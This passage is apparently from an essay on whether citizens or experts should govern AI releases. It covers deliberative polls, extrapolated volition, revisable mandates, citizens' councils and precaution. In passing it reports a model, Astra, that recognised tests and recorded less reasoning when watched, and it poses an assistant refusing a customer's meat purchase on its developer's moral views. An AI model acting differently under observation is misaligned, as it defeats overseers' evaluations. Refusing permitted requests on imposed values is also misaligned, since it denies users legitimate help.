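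The procedure works less well when the experts are all uncertain. If they can only narrow the chance of success with containment to between 10% and 30%, its expected value is between 3 and 9, and the arbitrator cannot tell whether it exceeds 6. Kitcher wants a record of what each group of experts estimates and how many informed deliberators trust that group. The arbitrator then follows the majority view among the people whom deliberators most often regard as experts. This records the disagreement, but the procedure still has to produce a number, even if no number deserves much confidence. Kitcher also has the deliberators revise their list once the research has produced results, which probably helps more.

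Kitcher uses ideal deliberation as a standard for judging institutions, without requiring real people's consent. He thinks that trying to stage it for a whole population would probably be an extremely bad idea. A funding agency does well if its decisions match what the ideal deliberators would have chosen, so someone has to guess what they would have chosen.

He also assumes away a serious difficulty for AI. He excludes experts who stand to gain or lose from a project, and he considers that the best-informed people might all have a stake. He answers that, for his purposes, he can imagine experts with the same knowledge and no stake, but a government that wants to know what Astra can do has to consult actual experts.

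### Fishkin's considered judgments

Fishkin replaces the ideal deliberators with a random sample of real citizens. He argues that if the sample resembles the population at the start, its considered judgments show what the population would think under the same good conditions. A few hundred people actually reach those judgments, but the rest of the population has not agreed to them. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) say that a deliberative poll reports a hypothetical public will.

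The organisers choose the briefing material and the experts who inform the citizens. They also write the questionnaire, so participants can choose only among the options it offers. This matters when nobody knows the consequences, because citizens may want to attach conditions. A participant might accept the release of a model only if the company could withdraw it within a day. She can express that condition only if the organisers thought to include it, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly could write it into their recommendations.

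### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and Bostrom's indirect approach

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence work out what people would want if they were better informed, without briefing them or holding a vote. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be and had developed together. The AI would model how each person's wishes would change under those conditions and act where the results agreed.

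He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. He would need a long education before agreeing to a wish at a medium distance, and he would find one at a long distance incomprehensible. The scheme also doesn't measure agreement between people by simple majority, since a weak and confused preference held by 60% might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

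Yudkowsky says more about uncertainty than Kitcher or Fishkin does. When the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, he wants the system to keep options open. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should refer the problem to a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. When he published, he was already unsure whether to build in the rules about agreement from the start. But a human institution could apply the same asymmetry without a superintelligence, by requiring wider agreement for an irreversible step than for a delay.

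Yudkowsky's proposal relies on a prediction of whether people would consent. The system is supposed to replace itself or switch off if people would object to having their wishes extrapolated, but the system decides whether they would object, and its programmers choose its starting point. Yudkowsky warns against humans reasoning this way about each other. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should not believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's true wishes. The same warning applies to an official who overrides the public in the name of its informed preferences.

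In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends specifying a procedure for finding the right values instead of writing down final values. He argues that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, since no ethical theory has majority support among them, and that earlier generations confidently held moral views that now seem appalling. A fixed list would probably preserve our mistakes, while a procedure could use whatever people or machines learned later. This argument applies equally to lists drawn up by experts and by the public. Bostrom also discusses letting people review a forecast of the outcome before the system acts, which would add some actual consent.

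Learning may change what people value, which is a difficulty for all these proposals. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on a discussion forum, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. If years of education turned the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, the scientist's wishes would be poor evidence of what the hunter-gatherer had wanted. Kitcher limits the problem by having people first apply new information to goals they already hold. A few days' briefing about Astra is unlikely to turn anyone into a different person, so the objection is much stronger against Yudkowsky's long-distance extrapolation than against a deliberative poll.

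His proposal also can't help with present decisions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates it as a plan for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with a complicated goal. Nobody deciding whether to release Astra had that confidence. Decisions like that one require someone to brief real people.

### Why ask the public if experts would judge better

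A critic could accept all this and still prefer experts, because some people may be better than others at weighing the facts once they are available. Holst and Molander take this possibility seriously in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*. They quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who expects someone who knows moral arguments and has plenty of time to reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither advantage. Holst and Molander add that such a person need not behave any better than other people or have a higher moral status.

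Steingrüber and Baum distinguish instrumental reasons for asking the public anyway, which concern the quality of the results, from non-instrumental reasons, which concern how a decision treats people, whatever the results. If experts judge better than the public, most of the instrumental reasons fail.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports this reply only if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under those conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. A majority of 101 independent voters is right about 84% of the time if each has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. A shared briefing makes independence hard to achieve, because one misleading chart can push everyone towards the same mistake. Steingrüber and Baum also note that experts could vote among themselves, and that the theorem assumes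 a correct answer exists, which many defenders of participation doubt.

The non-instrumental argument starts from that doubt and from reasonable disagreement about how an AI should behave. Steingrüber and Baum say the two together leave a "justificatory gap". Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for a customer because the developer's ethicists think eating it is wrong. The ethicists may be right, but they cannot prove it to her if she reasonably disagrees, even if they have thought about it more carefully. Defenders of participation hope that giving her a say would fill the gap.

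Steingrüber and Baum think this argument needs four claims, and they find difficulties with each:

- A developer can coerce users through an AI's rules.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure could justify it.
- Experts could not prevent or justify it in another way.

The customer is not coerced if she can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop herself, but she would be if nearly all shopping went through that one assistant. So experts could avoid much of the problem by making sure people can choose among several differently trained systems.

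That solution works for the shopper but not for a hospital patient whose records an attacker steals with Astra's help. She never chose Astra, and using another model would not protect her. Steingrüber and Baum write about users, but the justificatory gap looks more serious for bystanders, who cannot opt out of a risk that nobody can prove acceptable. The case for involving the public is therefore probably stronger for risk tolerance and the pace of development than for an assistant's manners.

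Experts might also try to justify their choices with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Under one such rule, the decision-maker scores an action under each moral view, weights each score by their confidence in that view, and adds the results. Suppose a developer is 30% confident that helping someone buy meat is seriously wrong, and gives refusing 10 points if so. It is 70% confident that refusing is unjustified meddling, which would lose 3 points. Refusing scores 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, so the assistant refuses. If the developer's confidence were 20% and 80%, refusing would score 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the assistant would help. The customer has as much reason to dispute these percentages as she had to dispute the ethicists' original opinion.

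Democratic procedures need justifying too. Votes and discussions need rules, which express values such as equality, and some people may reasonably reject them. What everyone can agree on may also be too little to regulate an AI system, and whoever fills in the rest is imposing values again. Steingrüber and Baum do not reject democratic procedures because of these problems, but they conclude that it may be that neither experts nor the public are enough alone. They describe hybrids in which experts could handle some situations and the public others, or the public could name the reasons that matter and experts could add any it missed or veto some. They leave open which questions should go to whom.

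### Who controls the briefing

Whoever briefs citizens on a value question can often determine their answer without saying anything false. For example, a citizen who would accept 500 blocked requests for each extra attack stopped will choose looser or stricter safeguards depending on how common the organisers say attacks are. If nobody knows the true rate, the organisers could defend either a high or a low figure as reasonable.

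The choice of experts can have the same effect. Kitcher describes how scientists who wanted money to map the human genome told the US Congress about coming medical breakthroughs. They did not explain that the immediate result would be many more genetic tests, often of little benefit to the patient, and perhaps new kinds of discrimination. Kitcher thinks the project was justifiable because of what biologists would learn from it. So the scientists may have won support for a decision that an informed public would have made anyway, but they left people unprepared for the tests and the possible discrimination.

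Earlier research choices can rule out options before anyone briefs the citizens. Kitcher imagines, without claiming it happened, that women would originally have preferred a contraceptive pill for men, but researchers ignored this and developed one for women. Years later, the female pill costs less and has fewer side effects because it has been developed for longer, so women choose it even when offered a male pill. A panel comparing two safeguard settings for an AI model could be in the same position if the developer had never worked on a third approach that the panel would have preferred.

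Organisers can invite experts who disagree. Participants then learn that a claim is disputed, but they still have to decide whom to believe. Holst and Molander discuss the clues that the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests using: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, each one's past record, and any interests or biases. With a new AI model these clues are rather weak. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only when they reached it independently, so it adds little if they all rely on the developer's tests. There is also hardly any past record to examine. Holst and Molander also cite research suggesting that lay people scrutinise an expert's arguments less closely than another lay person's, because they assume that the expert knows what she is talking about.

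Citizens could call their own witnesses, so that the organisers would not make the whole selection. Holst and Molander discuss lay influence over the choice of experts, and warn that people who struggle to assess an expert's claims will also struggle to pick the right expert. A panel might ask to hear from an engineer who doubted Astra's safeguards, but it would first have to know that such doubts existed. Even then, without legal powers, it could not make the company send her or release her from a promise of confidentiality.

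If outside specialists and interested groups check the briefing before citizens see it, they can catch errors, loaded wording and missing arguments. They are less able to check a figure that only the company could reproduce, or to notice that the briefing omits a test no outsider has heard of.

Holst and Molander want to hold experts to account more generally, and they group the possible measures by what they act on:

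- **Conduct.** Experts should give their evidence and arguments in writing. Institutions should review their performance and exclude people with a poor record or a stake in the matter.
- **Judgments.** Other specialists, officials, interested groups and the wider public should be able to question experts about their assumptions and make them explain what they do not know.
- **Working conditions.** Experts should work in groups drawn from different disciplines and schools of thought, because someone reasoning alone tends to look for arguments that support what she already believes.

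Holst and Molander take the European Commission's written rules for its advisers as an example of good practice. Under these rules, experts should point out the evidence behind their advice, any remaining uncertainty and any divergent views. They add that actual practice may fall short of the rules.

All these measures are harder to apply to AI. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext argues in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that a handful of private firms hold much of the expertise that oversight requires. Banning experts with a stake would exclude most people who have worked on Astra, but admitting them would let the company brief the people judging it. Publishing every test result would help critics, but it might show attackers how to get past the safeguards. Independent evaluators with access to the model would help a good deal, provided the company could not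 decide what they tested or reported.

Brown (2013) gives a principled reason to demand that access. *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics* argues that an institution cannot have authority over public matters while claiming to answer only to itself. A company whose tests determine what citizens hear about a danger has considerable authority of this kind. For questions too technical for direct participation, Brown suggests that experts act as the public's representatives. A scientific academy, for example, could authorise them for their social responsibility as well as their competence, and they would have to state the values behind their judgments. Citizens still could not check the engineering, but they would know which value judgments to question and whom to blame. Holst and Molander likewise conclude that institutions can reduce the problem of unequal knowledge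 but cannot remove it.

### Whether a briefed sample can speak for everyone else

Even an excellent briefing informs only the people who receive it. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks this is a decisive reason not to let mini-publics make binding decisions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she says that supporters of mini-publics want both a filter, which turns raw opinions into considered judgments, and a mirror, which makes the group resemble the population. She argues that the filter makes the group less representative. A good sample resembles the public when it arrives, but by the time it leaves, its members know things that other people don't and have often changed their minds. Presenting their conclusion as the voice of the people would therefore be "usurpation".

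Supporters could stop claiming that a briefed group mirrors the public and argue only that it makes better decisions. Lafont asks why its members should then resemble the public. A panel of experts might decide better, and so might a group that included foreigners or left out people with a bias, as courts do when they select juries. It would also be unclear why uninformed citizens should be allowed to elect governments.

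Supporters could also say that people should trust the panel's members because they are ordinary citizens too. Suppose 200 people deliberate about releasing an AI model, and 120 favour it and 80 oppose it. All of them heard the same evidence, so a citizen who was not there cannot tell which side she would have joined. She cannot trust both sides either. As Lafont points out, someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. The citizen could read the arguments and see which side persuades her, but then she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the panel's.

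Lafont also expects decisions that bypass the public to be fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a terrible crime. Lafont replies that demands for the death penalty would fail in Europe because most Europeans have settled that question for themselves. A bypassed public, she argues, remains easy to manipulate. If a panel of 200 imposed a pause on AI development, a politician who blamed the pause for lost jobs might soon find wide support.

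Defenders of mini-publics have answered in several ways. Fishkin would extend deliberation to the actual public through a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which many mini-publics across the country would discuss the same issue. He admits that this would be elaborate and expensive, but sees no obstacle except a lack of political will. It might suit a lasting question, such as whether anyone should build a superintelligence, but would be less practical for a release decision made within weeks.

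*Democracy without Shortcuts*, an overview of the debate named after Lafont's book, describes two other proposals. Mark Warren suggests holding many mini-publics on different issues, so that people could closely follow the ones they care about and choose to trust the rest. Ronald van Crombrugge prefers connecting an assembly to other institutions, and discusses a model that combines a citizens' petition, a mini-public, public consultation and parliamentary debate.

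Others argue that deference to a mini-public need not be blind. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, argues that if a chamber chosen by lottery shared power with an elected one, the public could examine the lottery chamber's proposals when they reached the elected chamber. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont replies to her critics by distinguishing political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. Open proceedings seem to address the informational sense most directly. People who can find out why a panel reached its decision may still reject its reasons and have no way to change the result.

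Lafont supports mini-publics that do not have the final say, so the two sides are closer than they sound. The passages from her book in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) explain how a minority could use a mini-public to challenge the majority. If a representative sample adopts the minority's view after a briefing, everyone else has a reason to look at the evidence again. Revel and Pénigaud similarly want people to treat the output of technologies that summarise collective judgments as guidance, not as binding decisions.

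AI companies complicate this compromise. Lafont compares mini-publics with decisions that citizens make themselves or through representatives they can vote out, but neither citizens nor legislators decided whether to release Astra. A briefed mini-public would have represented the public imperfectly, though surely better than the company's managers did. But if it could only advise, the company could ignore it, which Chwalisz names as a limitation of the public input that AI companies have sought so far. If its verdict were binding, Lafont's objection would apply in full. A law could instead require the legislature to debate the mini-public's recommendation and explain publicly any decision to reject it. This would partly meet both concerns, but it would take longer, and the legislators would depend on the companies for the same facts.

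## The reply that a mandate can be revised

Experts cannot brief citizens on what the experts themselves do not know. The second democratic reply is that citizens can judge without knowing the consequences, as long as they can change their instructions later. Similarly, a patient can sensibly start a new medicine without being sure it will suit her, as long as she can stop when side effects appear.

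A revisable mandate is an instruction from citizens that holds for a stated time or until a stated event, after which they review it. Its defenders concede a good deal to Brennan, since they accept that the first instruction may be wrong. They rely less on citizens' foresight and more on whoever has the job of noticing the mistake.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a fixed term, in which the mandate lapses on a known date unless citizens renew it. A company that likes the current rules then cannot prevent a review by denying that anything has gone wrong. But because the date is set in advance, the review can come long after harm begins. A two-year term for rules on Astra would bring citizens back only after two years, even if criminals had been using the model to shut down hospitals since the third month.

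Citizens can instead name an event that triggers a review, such as the first time a model breaks into a well-defended system without human guidance. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, says its government now does something similar by holding an assembly for every category of AI risk and involving the people whom AI systems have harmed.

A conditional rule takes the form "if X is shown, then Y", and it applies without another meeting. For example, citizens could decide that if independent testers show that a model can hack into hospitals, the company must restrict access until its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts. On a website describing a framework for locally governed AI, Tang recommends a technical version, in which a system automatically returns to its earlier state when it breaches a threshold. A conditional rule is faster than a triggered review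 but requires more foresight, because citizens must choose the response before they see the problem. It can also loosen protections. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

In an emergency, officials may have to act before any assembly could meet, but citizens can agree in advance on what officials may do. They might let a regulator suspend access to a model for up to ten days, provided it publishes its reasons, and forbid it to search users' private conversations for suspects. Citizens can set these limits without predicting the emergency, as long as they know which powers they would tolerate, and most people have some experience of officials with too much power or too little.

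### Frazier's council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes combining a fixed term with triggered review. A council of 100 randomly selected US citizens would study AI and model constitutions for three months and then serve for two years.

The council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three. A company that didn't want those contracts could ignore the council, though Frazier expects few to do so.

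The chosen constitutions would stand for two years. Meanwhile the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test how models behave under each one and look for new risks. If capabilities outgrew a constitution, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments. The next council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

A standing council has a practical advantage over a new panel because its members already know the basics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a European panel of about 150 citizens that took three months and three sessions to produce 23 recommendations. Frazier's council would need only an explanation of what had changed, which might take a few weeks.

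CAISI would have a lot of influence, however, because it would help to prepare the briefing, decide whether a change was serious enough for a review, and propose the amendments. If it missed a danger, or had political reasons to play one down, the council might not reconsider the constitutions until the term ended. Frazier could reduce this dependence by letting, say, 25 members call a meeting, though they would still have to hear about the danger from somebody.

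Frazier also advises legislators to regulate outcomes instead of features of today's models, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The advice is sensible for citizens too, because a mandate about outcomes should need less frequent revision. A limit on model size becomes useless once engineers can get the same ability from a smaller model, but a limit on successful attacks would still apply. The drawback is that regulators can count attacks only after people have suffered them, whereas they can measure a model's size before release.

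### Landemore and Tang's global assemblies

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, written after a July 2026 appeal by economists and AI researchers, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes starting with a quick answer and improving it. AI systems would first question hundreds of millions of people online and, within months, produce an interim statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. Participants in a live online deliberation would then test and rewrite it. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

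Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because users of AI platforms may not represent humanity and the models summarising their answers have values of their own. She defends it as better than nothing if time runs out. No court would enforce the final document, but she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. That comparison is a little awkward for a draft meant to be provisional, because a text that gains authority through repeated citation also becomes harder to change.

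Landemore and Tang have since addressed the pace of development directly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and be sure of a hare. The stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over rivals.

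Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A company should slow down if it thinks the chance that every rival will do so is above 40%. If it has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five will is only about 33%, so it races. If it thinks each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five will is about 59%, so it slows down.

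For this reason, Landemore and Tang think that companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. They need someone all sides trust to verify what each lab is doing. Evaluators hired by the labs, applying thresholds the labs wrote, would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

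Such an assembly would have to balance its freedom to revise a slowdown against companies' need to rely on it. If the assembly could lift the slowdown whenever it liked, each company would have a reason to prepare for the race to resume, and rivals who saw those preparations would trust that company less. Companies could rely more on a slowdown that ended when a published condition was met, such as a successful test of a new containment method, but the assembly would then have less freedom to respond to anything the condition did not cover.

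### Values first, review afterwards

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four jobs that an assembly might do. It recommends that citizens set values and acceptable risk at the start and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis has to be quick and needs expertise, and because sharing the details with an assembly might spread dangerous information. Officials would handle emergencies within bounds that citizens had already set.

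This is a more modest role than Landemore and Tang have in mind, and it suits the slow pace of an assembly. But the jobs depend on one another. Suppose a regulator suspends Astra for ten days after an attack, and an assembly later reviews whether the suspension was justified. The assembly has to rely on the specialists' diagnosis to know whether Astra was involved. If the specialists wrongly blamed Astra, the assembly might approve a suspension that had no basis.

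### What has to go right

For revision to protect people, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the mandate. The harm must also be reversible, and the correction must come in time. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all four hold only about 41% of the time.

Noticing harm early depends heavily on testing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, monitor how its capabilities evolve and give policymakers reliable information. But their tests may not be reliable. Rodriguez reports that the model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not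 establish whether Astra was safe.

An investigator may know about a harm without being able to connect it to the citizens' decision. If thieves used three AI models and a leaked password to enter a hospital's network, it may be impossible to tell whether a stricter constitution for one of the models would have stopped them.

People can undo mistakes with some AI systems but not others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or change its safeguards. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people hold copies that it cannot recall. Withdrawing a model also does not reverse harm already done, such as the sale of stolen medical records.

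Governments may also be too slow to revise a mandate in time. Three state legislators from New York and Illinois, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026), wrote in September that AI would probably advance faster than governments currently act. They asked the leading companies to negotiate limits on their pace among themselves, with third parties checking compliance, but insisted that this should not replace legislation. Companies could probably act sooner than a legislature, but citizens would be relying on the organisations that their mandate was meant to control.

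#### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a general reason to doubt that these conditions will hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

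A mandate for AI could run into this problem even if the software remained easy to change. Suppose hospitals have spent two years arranging their work around an assistant that reads patients' records, and an assembly then discovers that the assistant misses a rare illness. Engineers could switch it off in a minute, but the hospitals may no longer have the staff to read the records themselves.

Frazier's plan might increase this kind of dependence. He expects large firms and other users to prefer models that meet the council's standard, which would extend its influence beyond federal contracts. Those firms would build products around the chosen constitutions and then lobby against changing them, so the first mandate would be harder to revise the more successful it was.

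Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to correct, so the dilemma doesn't refute the case for revisable mandates, but it does mean that citizens have to protect the possibility of revision from the start. For example, they could require hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work without the assistant. The hospitals would pay for those staff every year, including years when nothing went wrong.

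### How far a two-year mandate can fall behind

The length of a term matters because of the pace of AI progress. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold over the same period. On the faster trend, it would grow by about two thirds during Frazier's three-month briefing.

Both doubling times come from work on "time horizons". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave about four months, although the institute used an 80% success rate.

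These figures are a weak basis for choosing a term. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling choice, which lowered the estimates for some recent models by up to 20%. Progress may also slow or speed up. A model that handles tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous, since the danger depends on which tasks it can do, who has access to it and how well other people defend themselves.

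Still, the figures are good enough to compare calendar review with triggered review. Suppose citizens ask to meet again when the measure reaches four times its level at their first decision, and the review then takes three months.

| Doubling time | Level after a two-year term | Time until the trigger | Level when the triggered review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | 14 months | 5.4 times |
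| 4 months | 64 times | 8 months | 6.7 times |
| 89 days | almost 300 times | 6 months | 8.1 times |

The fixed term leaves citizens exposed to any error in the forecast, because the level at the end varies from 11 to almost 300 times the original. With the trigger, it varies only from 5.4 to 8.1 times. To finish their review by the time the measure had quadrupled, citizens would have to set the trigger lower, at about 2.4 times the original level if the measure doubled every four months.

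Progress is less smooth than this calculation assumes, since a new model can jump well past a threshold. The trigger also works only if somebody measures the right thing. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) points out that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark. Two companies with equally dangerous models might therefore report different results, only one of which would trigger a review.

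A fixed date works better than a trigger when nobody thought to measure the harm. If children were gradually losing the habit of reading because of AI tutors, the end of a term would bring the citizens back, but a cybersecurity trigger would not. A mandate therefore needs both a trigger and a final date, as Frazier proposes, though two years seems long for decisions about what models may do. With a four-month doubling time, a one-year term would limit the growth to a factor of 8. It would also cost more and leave each council less time to learn from its decisions.

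Developers could also be required to wait while citizens deliberate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation on 30 November 2026 that included safety thresholds companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies used powerful new models to develop their successors. A standing council might complete a review in that time, but a new panel that took three months, like the European one, would use all 90 days.

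### Whether citizens can tell that a mandate has failed

Brennan thinks voters can't check their results the way his yacht owner can, by seeing whether she has reached Bermuda. In his post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he imagines that voters elect a Full Employment Party, whose only goal is to reduce unemployment, and that unemployment then doubles over four years. The party may have failed, or it may have done as well as anyone could in terrible conditions. To tell which, voters would have to know what other policies would have achieved, and that requires the social science that Christiano's division of labour was meant to spare them.

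The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose that under the looser safeguard setting, which stops 95 of every 100 attacks, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks in a year and 50 succeed. Citizens then demand the stricter setting, which stops 99 of every 100. Criminals attempt 10,000 attacks the next year, and 100 succeed. Successful attacks have doubled, so the stricter setting looks like a failure, although the looser one would have let through 500. An assembly that saw only the number of successful attacks might wrongly revise its mandate to return to the looser setting.

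Independent evaluators could supply the missing comparison by counting the attempts as well as the successes. Brennan anticipates this and replies that if citizens were good at choosing between experts' evaluations, they would hardly need Christiano's scheme. This seems too quick, since citizens might be unable to choose between two theories of employment and still understand a report that 10,000 attempts led to 100 successes. His objection is much stronger where evaluators disagree about what would have happened otherwise, as they probably would about a slowdown's effect on foreign competitors.

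A review assembly would have more time and help than Brennan's voters. Its members could ask evaluators which comparison they had used and why, and hear from people who thought it was wrong. They would again depend on a briefing, so the company or agency under review should not write it. Citizens who had set the original mandate would know best what they had meant by it, but they might be reluctant to admit a mistake. An assembly could reasonably include some of them alongside new members.

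Observable triggers reduce the problem in another way. If citizens have agreed to meet after any AI-assisted attack that closes a hospital, the review can begin without proof that their mandate caused the closure. But the mandate may not be at fault, and if citizens are called back every month for nothing, they may stop paying attention. They therefore have to decide how many unnecessary meetings to accept to avoid missing a real failure, which is another judgment about inductive risk.

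Revising a mandate this way works best for outcomes that people can count. Citizens may also have asked for an AI that respects users' independence, and evaluators could disagree for years about whether it does. Tang suggests a useful question for any review in that case: can the people affected correct the system, and do their corrections change it? Someone who complained and saw no result can answer from experience, without a research study.

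### Choices that nobody can reverse

None of these designs helps if the first mistake is permanent. Once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, an assembly cannot recall them, though it can forbid further releases. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might have no institutions left to revise anything. The Korea Times cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. Many experts would give a different figure, but nobody could correct a decision after that outcome.

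The argument then depends on precaution, which here means giving up some benefit now to avoid a harm that nobody can yet measure or rule out. An example with known probabilities shows most easily why reversibility matters. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 90 if it is not, and the chance of harm is 5%. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 9. The company would then release the model only if it were safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Waiting is therefore better, even though an immediate release would be worthwhile if the company had no later chance to release.

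If people could reverse the release quickly enough to limit the harm to 10, an immediate release would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, slightly more than waiting. So citizens with the same values, facing the same 5% risk, should wait if the harm is permanent but go ahead if they can stop it early. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the underlying argument in 1974 about building on natural land, which a society can postpone but would find hard to reverse.

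Waiting is worth this much only because the tests would settle the question. If nobody learned anything from them and the company then released the model anyway, the expected value would fall to 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 90 = 4.05. Before asking for a delay, citizens would need to hear what researchers expected to learn from it or which safeguards engineers could build in the meantime. If experts cannot estimate the chance of harm, citizens can't do this calculation. If they choose caution anyway, they must say how much benefit they would give up for it.

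Slowing or stopping AI development could have serious drawbacks. Amodei wants to slow it down but opposes pausing or stopping it altogether. According to Common Dreams, he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. Members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control. In reply to one common worry, Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that these models could still transform medicine and science. That reduces the drawbacks but does not remove them, because a stronger model might find a treatment that present ones cannot.

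Delay can also cause permanent losses. A later legislature could repeal a ban, but it could not help a patient who had already died for lack of a treatment, and it might not be able to regain a lead lost to another country. A rule against all irreversible steps would therefore give citizens no guidance when both options are irreversible. They would have to compare the losses, including how many people each would affect and whether humanity could recover.

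Citizens can at least make the precaution revisable. They might pause a class of models for six months and require a new vote to extend the pause. Before each vote, evaluators would report what they had learned, and doctors, businesses and others would describe what had been lost because of the delay. If the evaluators had learned nothing after two extensions, a third would be hard to justify as a way of gaining information. Citizens would then have to choose between accepting a danger that nobody could measure and giving up the benefits until someone could measure it.

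## Experiments that brief citizens and measure what changes

Both democratic replies assume that citizens can take in a briefing and judge better afterwards. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll could test part of this assumption. Its participants discussed a Colorado law that covers consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use AI to make decisions about people.

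People often change their answers between two surveys even if nobody has briefed them, so if support for a proposal rose by 12 percentage points among participants and 4 points among controls, the event would probably account for only 8 of the 12. The lab's summary of the poll describes the design but leaves the results to a separate final report, so it does not show which opinions changed or how much anyone learned. The size of the groups limits what the poll could have found. If half of each group supported a proposal at the end, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 9 points between the 202 national participants and their 273 controls, and up to 18 points between the 52 Colorado participants and their 67 controls. Adjusting for people's first answers would narrow these margins somewhat, but the Colorado sample could still have revealed only large changes of opinion.

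Comparing participants with a control group that receives nothing can't show whether the briefing or the discussion changed people's minds. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll on the future of the state, therefore used two control groups, one of which received the video briefing. Suppose support for a proposal rose by 2 points in the group that received nothing, by 7 in the group that watched the video and by 10 among full participants. The briefing would account for about 5 points and the rest of the event for about 3.

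The October poll covered systems that predict things about people, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent, not generative AI such as chatbots. Companies already use these predictive systems and specialists can measure their mistakes, so most of what participants didn't know was something specialists could tell them.

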